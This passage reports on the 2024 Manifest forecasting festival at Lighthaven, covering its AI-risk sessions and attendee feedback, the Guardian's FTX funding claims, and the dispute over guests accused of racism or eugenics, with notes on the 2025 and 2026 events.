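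Daniel Filan's favourite policy was for courts to award extra damages for smaller AI accidents that were, in some sense, near misses for a disaster that killed everyone. Courts can make a company pay for an accident, but nobody would be left to sue after such a disaster, so the threat of damages would do little to prevent it. Extra damages for the smaller accidents would give companies a financial reason to avoid the larger risk too. Filan drew on proposals by Hanson and the law professor Gabriel Weil, and planned to discuss what still needed resolving. One difficulty would presumably be deciding which accidents counted as near misses.

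Other hosts discussed what AI risk meant for people's lives. Glouberman and Gretta Duleba asked how someone who thinks disaster is likely can still have goals, children or fun. Stephen Weeks's session, "AI Waifus Are A War Crime", was instead about whether it is wrong to create intelligent beings to serve as assistants and companions.

Of the six most prominent AI-risk writers and researchers on the guest list, only Ajeya Cotra had a session about her work, an interview with Filan. It was at the same time as the debate between Elmore and Chau. Soares, Grace, Carlsmith and Miles aren't on the schedule, and Yudkowsky is on it only for the auction of his hat and tie on Sunday night.

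Between sessions, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog discussed moral philosophy with Carlsmith, including how an infinite universe would affect ethics. If there are already infinitely many happy people, it is hard to say that making one more person happy improves the total. Carlsmith thought infinities caused so much trouble for ethics and theories of knowledge that there might be no precise facts about them. Bentham's Bulldog disagreed, but found Carlsmith as impressive in person as in writing.

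### How it went

People who filled in the feedback form gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend Manifest to a friend. This is good evidence that they enjoyed it, but it doesn't show what people who stayed away thought or whether anyone became a better forecaster. The score is hard to compare with the first Manifest's 10, which was a median, or with LessOnline's average of 8.7, which may have come from a different question.

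Attendees who wrote about the weekend mostly praised the people they met. Seliger, who had lost his tongue to cancer and was hard to understand, was used to strangers treating him as stupid, but almost nobody at Manifest did. The trip was his first in a long time that was mainly for fun. The blogger Tracing Woodgrains, who gave a talk on the economy of the children's game Neopets, often sat alone at the edge of gatherings and wondered if they were worth the effort, but he didn't at Manifest. Byrne Hobart, who writes about finance, thought five minutes of conversation gave a more tangible sense of someone than years of occasional emails.

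These writers may have had a better time than most. Strangers kept coming up to Bentham's Bulldog to ask if he was the blogger, and many people recognised Seliger too. A visitor nobody had read might have found it harder to start a conversation.

Weinberg had spent the previous week too excited to sleep past sunrise. The name badges hadn't arrived, the caterers were slow to reply, and people kept buying tickets, so food might run out. She had built the scheduling app from scratch because she disliked the alternatives. She was in the last month of pregnancy and had planned to stay mostly at the registration desk.

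Three organisers couldn't keep track of 600 people once the festival began, so they left almost everything to volunteers and hired staff. Weinberg had expected to spend the weekend dealing with emergencies, but she had time to wander around checking whether people seemed happy. When she met colleagues on the campus, each tended to assume the other had a problem to report, but neither did. Only a small minority of the feedback was negative, but those comments bothered her for days.

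The weekend also paid off for Lightcone, which by Lighthaven's account made money on it, unlike on LessOnline.

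## The dispute over Manifest's guests and what followed

On 16 June 2024, a week after Manifest ended, the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was by then in prison for fraud. According to Quillette, the journalists alleged that Lightcone had used his money to buy Lighthaven, and that conferences there had given a platform to racists, misogynists and eugenicists.

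An attendee who posts as Maniano criticised both the article and the guest list on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 June. Austin Chen replied to both there the next day, and Quillette published its defence of the festival on 19 June. People tended to argue about the money and the guests together, although the journalists could be right about one but not the other.

### The FTX money

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. To repay its creditors, the people winding it up, known as the estate, tried to recover money FTX had given away. Lightcone had received grants from FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, and the estate sued to get them back.

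Oliver Habryka denied on Twitter that any FTX money was used to buy the campus. He also pointed out that the company holding the property belonged to the Center for Applied Rationality, a related nonprofit, not Lightcone. He said he had never received the journalists' request for comment. Quillette complained that the Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections, even though many people had alerted the journalists and their editor.

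Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so he had never planned for the campus to break even. So FTX may have influenced the project without paying for it. Large grants for other work can also make it easier for a nonprofit to take on an expensive building.

Lightcone settled with the estate for $1.7 million, about half of what FTX had given it, and spent another 15% of the grants on legal fees. Habryka had put most of his energy the year before into the case. If $1.7 million was about half, the grants came to roughly $3.4 million, well below the $5 million in the headline, and Habryka did not explain the difference. Because the two sides settled, no court decided how much Lightcone owed.

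The $1.7 million came from Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and from that fund's parent organisation. They treated it partly as an advance on later donations. When the fund recommends a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay only half of it, until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million.

### The disputed invitations

Maniano thought the Guardian article was flawed but agreed that Manifest had given a platform to "a lot of problematic people". Maniano was comfortable applying the label of eugenics or human biodiversity (HBD) to eight of the special guests at LessOnline and Manifest. HBD is the claim that races differ genetically in intelligence or behaviour.

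Some of those eight may have been guests only of LessOnline, so they made up at most 14% of the 57 guests listed on Manifest's website. The label also covers quite different views. For example, someone can want parents to be able to screen embryos for disease without believing anything about race.

Chen defended seven invitations in his reply. The most disputed invitation went to Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer who had published white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Quillette answered that Hanania had apologised for this and now spent much of his time mocking the populist right. Chen had invited him because Hanania supported prediction markets. Hanania had run a forecasting competition with Manifold and written to the CFTC, the US futures regulator, in defence of Kalshi. Chen found some of his tweets "quite distasteful" and would not have invited him because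 of those tweets alone.

Jonathan Anomaly, a former professor at Duke and Penn, had written a paper called "Defending Eugenics", and the Guardian called him a eugenicist. Quillette objected that many readers would take this to mean something like "Nazi". Anomaly used "eugenics" to mean voluntary choices, such as screening embryos, not forced sterilisation. Chen had heard him speak about estimating an embryo's traits from many genetic variants at once, and was impressed that an idea from science fiction might be nearly practical.

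Simone and Malcolm Collins campaign for people to have more children. Chen agreed with them about this, had enjoyed their books on dating, governance and religion, and found them energetic speakers. Maniano noted that the Guardian had wrongly described them as effective altruists.

Chen wanted Brian Chau to debate Holly Elmore about pausing AI. The Guardian accused Chau of racism and sexism on the basis of another journalist's article. Quillette replied that the best-known example was a false statement about George Floyd's criminal record, which it considered a small error and no evidence of racism.

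Stephen Grugett had invited the other two, the physicist Steve Hsu and Razib Khan, who writes about genetics. Chen knew their work less well but had liked talking to them. According to Quillette, the Guardian criticised Khan for writing for a far-right-leaning magazine and for once sending a letter to a white-nationalist website, without objecting to anything he had said. A blogger complained that the article's only criticism of Hsu was that people had once protested against him.

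The Guardian also called Robin Hanson misogynistic. Quillette said this was a poor summary of a long and varied career. Even Maniano found it a bit unfair, despite thinking some of Hanson's writing was in bad taste.

### What it was like to be there

Maniano was as worried about the crowd as about the guests, who had drawn people curious about HBD. These people would test strangers' reactions with slurs or with euphemisms such as an interest in "demographics". Another forum user guessed that more than 10% of attendees would have joined in such discussions, but warned readers not to rely on the figure and suggested a survey. Maniano still had a good time and would probably go again.

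A volunteer at the festival had seen much the same and would have stayed away if they had known. Chen had not witnessed anything close to unacceptable himself, but two people had used the feedback form to describe interactions that he thought were. He hoped he would have spoken out against, for example, the use of a homophobic slur. Manifest had security guards at the entrance, two people whom attendees could contact about problems, and a short list of people banned for past misconduct.

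Isa, a Black attendee, almost didn't go because of Hanania. In the comments on Chen's post, she wrote that it "did not feel great" to walk past as someone asked him why he thought Black people did so badly in so many areas. But many of the "edgy" people were very nice to her, one listened when she explained what she disliked about his tweets, and their presence did not spoil the festival for her.

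Isa prefers places where people can have such conversations, but she knew that many others, including other Black people, would not have felt fine afterwards. She was not satisfied with the answer that those people just don't belong at Manifest. She pointed out that US civil rights law, which Hanania criticises, is the reason she has basic rights, and she asked people not to treat an immediate bad reaction to him as a lack of curiosity.

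Her comment doesn't fit the simplest version of either side's account. She enjoyed the event and was treated kindly, but she also faced a difficulty that most attendees did not.

### Who comes and who stays away

Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, would normally have been keen to attend a forecasting festival. He stayed away because of the people with "edgy" opinions, and thought the organizers underestimated how much Manifest lost when people like him didn't come. He wanted to talk about forecasting, not balance out someone like Hanania.

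The organisers had a similar worry a couple of months before the festival, when Chen, Rachel Weinberg and Saul Munn discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. If a few reasonable people stay away, the rest of the crowd becomes edgier on average, which may put off other reasonable people. Chen tried to prevent this by inviting guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", such as Katja Grace, Misha Glouberman and Joe Carlsmith, and later thought he could have done more of this.

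In the same discussion, Chen told Wildeford that people could come to Manifest and talk only about forecasting. If Wildeford wanted a more serious conference, Chen hoped somebody would run one. Weinberg added that nobody on the team thought the festival was fun because it was edgy. Weinberg said they could have invited Hanania to a dull conference in a hotel, or sung songs around the fire at Lighthaven with only the kindest people they knew. This answers the charge that they enjoyed the controversy, but it also means they could have left Hanania out without making the festival less fun.

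Tracing Woodgrains gave the fullest defence of Hanania's presence. Hanania had publicly defended prediction markets and had praised Woodgrains's essay in favour of surrogacy, a subject that mattered personally to Woodgrains. He had also invited Woodgrains onto his podcast to talk about leaving Mormonism and about his sexuality. Woodgrains thought that Hanania challenged a mostly right-wing audience on subjects like animal suffering and immigration, and that critics noticed only the influence in the other direction. If Wildeford wouldn't come with Hanania there, Woodgrains would rather Wildeford stayed away.

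They also disagreed about what Hanania had said. Wildeford first cited an essay about pronouns and genocide, but withdrew the example after others pointed out that he had misread it. He then cited a tweet about crime containing the words "these people are animals", which he took to be about Black people. Another forum user contacted Hanania, who said he had meant criminals and those who make excuses for them, and called the tweet "unthinking". Jeff Kaufman suspected that Hanania was being ambiguous on purpose, to make racist statements more acceptable while still being able to claim he meant something innocent. Some others believed Hanania, and some thought he didn't deserve a charitable reading because of his past.

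Wildeford later apologised to the organisers for any stress his comments had caused. He respected their right to run the festival as they wished and did not think badly of people for meeting Hanania, but he still wouldn't attend an event that gave Hanania a platform.

### Controversial or exclusionary?

Ben Millwood thought the problem was "exclusionary" beliefs, such as racism and transphobia, rather than "controversial" ones, because exclusionary beliefs hurt some of the people who might otherwise join the discussion. People disagree strongly about nuclear power and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but nobody would mind hearing about either at Manifest. If organisers made this distinction, they could turn away a few speakers without becoming wary of every heated subject.

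A commenter called River replied that any belief will put somebody off, and gave the example of an opponent of nuclear power who might refuse to attend a conference with a speaker who supports it. River thought that people were free to stay away, but that asking organisers to remove the speaker was a way of controlling others. Millwood answered that it matters what the belief is about, because a supporter of nuclear power is not questioning whether the opponent should be in the room.

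Ben Stewart tested this with a thought experiment. Suppose Alice believes everyone called Bob is a secret evil alien whom she should attack. River agreed that organisers could turn Alice away because she might commit a crime, but not because of the belief itself. Kaufman suggested a harder case, in which Alice thinks Bobs' interests don't matter morally but promises to follow the rules and treat Bobs respectfully. Another commenter thought few Bobs would feel safe at a conference where people discussed this, especially if governments had a history of denying Bobs rights.

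Ozzie Gooen, a special guest at Manifest who would have preferred some of the disputed guests not to come, also doubted that organisers could apply the distinction cleanly. Chinese nationalists might feel excluded by a talk on defending Taiwan, and some people feel excluded by effective altruism. Erich Grunewald thought that organisers also avoid some subjects to protect their reputation. A talk by someone who thinks the Earth is flat might cause them trouble without excluding anyone.

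Millwood's distinction explains why Isa's position differed from that of someone who merely disliked Hanania's politics. It doesn't settle who should decide which beliefs count, or how much a guest's past statements should matter if the guest comes to talk about something else.

### Does an invitation imply endorsement?

Chen said he didn't endorse everything his guests believed. He cared more about whether a guest had something to add than whether they had "skeletons in their closet", and he thought a prediction market needed people who disagreed. Lighthaven's position was that renting out its campus was not an endorsement. That was easier to defend, because Lightcone had not picked the guests for Manifest.

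Lukas Finnveden thought the argument about free expression missed what Manifest had done. Hanania gave no talk, and Finnveden called his place on the guest list a symbolic gesture. If the organisers had left Hanania off the list and let him buy a ticket like anyone else, he would have been just as free to express his views. Chen did not think the distinction between speakers and special guests was major.

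Richard Ngo, who had been at LessOnline but not Manifest, strongly opposed attempts to police whom organisers invite. He argued that people who always obey taboos are less likely to have original ideas, and that taboos tend to spread because they are an easy way to win arguments. Wei Dai, who also posts on the forum, worried instead that if a community becomes known for announcing offensive truths, others may stop listening to it, and then its discoveries won't do much good.

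Another commenter, David T, wrote, "You don't pick truth when you pick your speaker lineup, you pick your audience." Chen later accepted something close to this. In an April 2025 podcast, *Austin Chen on Winning, Risk-Taking, and FTX*, he said that some people who wanted to argue about race had probably seen the speakers and decided that Manifest was the conference for them.

A listener complained that Chen seemed to see the problem as some people being too sensitive, when racism does real harm. Chen agreed that it does, and said he knew "approximately nothing" about HBD and had invited guests to talk about other things. He was open to the criticism that he should have looked into the consequences more carefully, but said that organisers have a lot to keep track of.

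### Whether effective altruism should keep its distance

Maniano wanted effective altruists to separate themselves more clearly from the rationalist community and to demand that rationalists stop inviting such guests. A rationalist replied that effective altruists had no right to demand this and would have to offer something valuable in return.

Chen thought Manifest was mostly not an effective altruist event, although all three organisers had pledged to give part of their income to charity and had been involved in EA Global conferences. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two communities apart, since they shared people, venues and the forum where this argument took place.

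Some people thought the argument itself was the problem. Caleb, who posts as calebp, guessed that at most a tenth as many effective altruists would have known about Hanania's invitation if nobody had discussed it there. Jason, another regular, answered that once the subject had come up, silence would have looked like consent, and criticism was the only way left to limit the damage.

Lightcone was already losing support from one of the movement's largest funders. By late 2024, Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, would no longer accept recommendations from its grant adviser, Open Philanthropy, to fund Lightcone. In his fundraising post, Habryka attributed this to worries about Moskovitz's reputation and a refusal to fund rationalist community building. He did not mention Manifest.

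### Manifest and LessOnline in 2025 and 2026

When Chen replied to the Guardian, the team hadn't decided whether to hold another Manifest. They returned to Lighthaven for one on 6–8 June 2025, with David Chee as head organiser and Weinberg as lead organiser, and Chen became an advisor. The website for Manifest (2025) named 51 guests and invited visitors to bet on whether those guests would turn up.

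Hanania and Hsu were on the list again, but Anomaly, Chau, Khan and the Collinses were not. The organisers may have dropped some of them because of the dispute, but they don't seem to have said so, and guests nobody had complained about, such as Agnes Callard and Ajeya Cotra, were missing too. The list included the journalists Kevin Roose and Dylan Matthews.

The programme was similarly mixed. Manifest's *Schedule* listed Robin Hanson on whether futarchy could fix culture, Scott Alexander on forecasting AI with the Book of Revelation, and an argument about AI between Nate Soares and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. The night market was free and open to the public.

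In 2026 LessOnline ran from 5 to 7 June, followed by Summer Camp and then Manifest from 12 to 14 June. LessOnline still let attendees fill much of its schedule, and the discount for buying tickets to all three events had risen from $200 to $350. Manifest's organisers had not tried to make the festival much smaller or more exclusive, and hoped for 500 to 650 people, close to their 2024 target.

The organisers' announcement promised "well-curated attendees" and "clear community guidelines", and asked for help finding thoughtful and kind people. The organisers said they were focusing on what attendees said they valued most. Some of that feedback may have come from people who disliked the atmosphere in 2024, but the announcement did not mention the dispute.

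Khan returned to Manifest in 2026. Hsu's podcast Manifold, which has no connection with the company, released a session with him as *Razib Khan at Manifest 2026* (2026). They discussed ancient DNA, embryo screening and conformity in universities, and the last part was called "Controversies and Closing Q&A".
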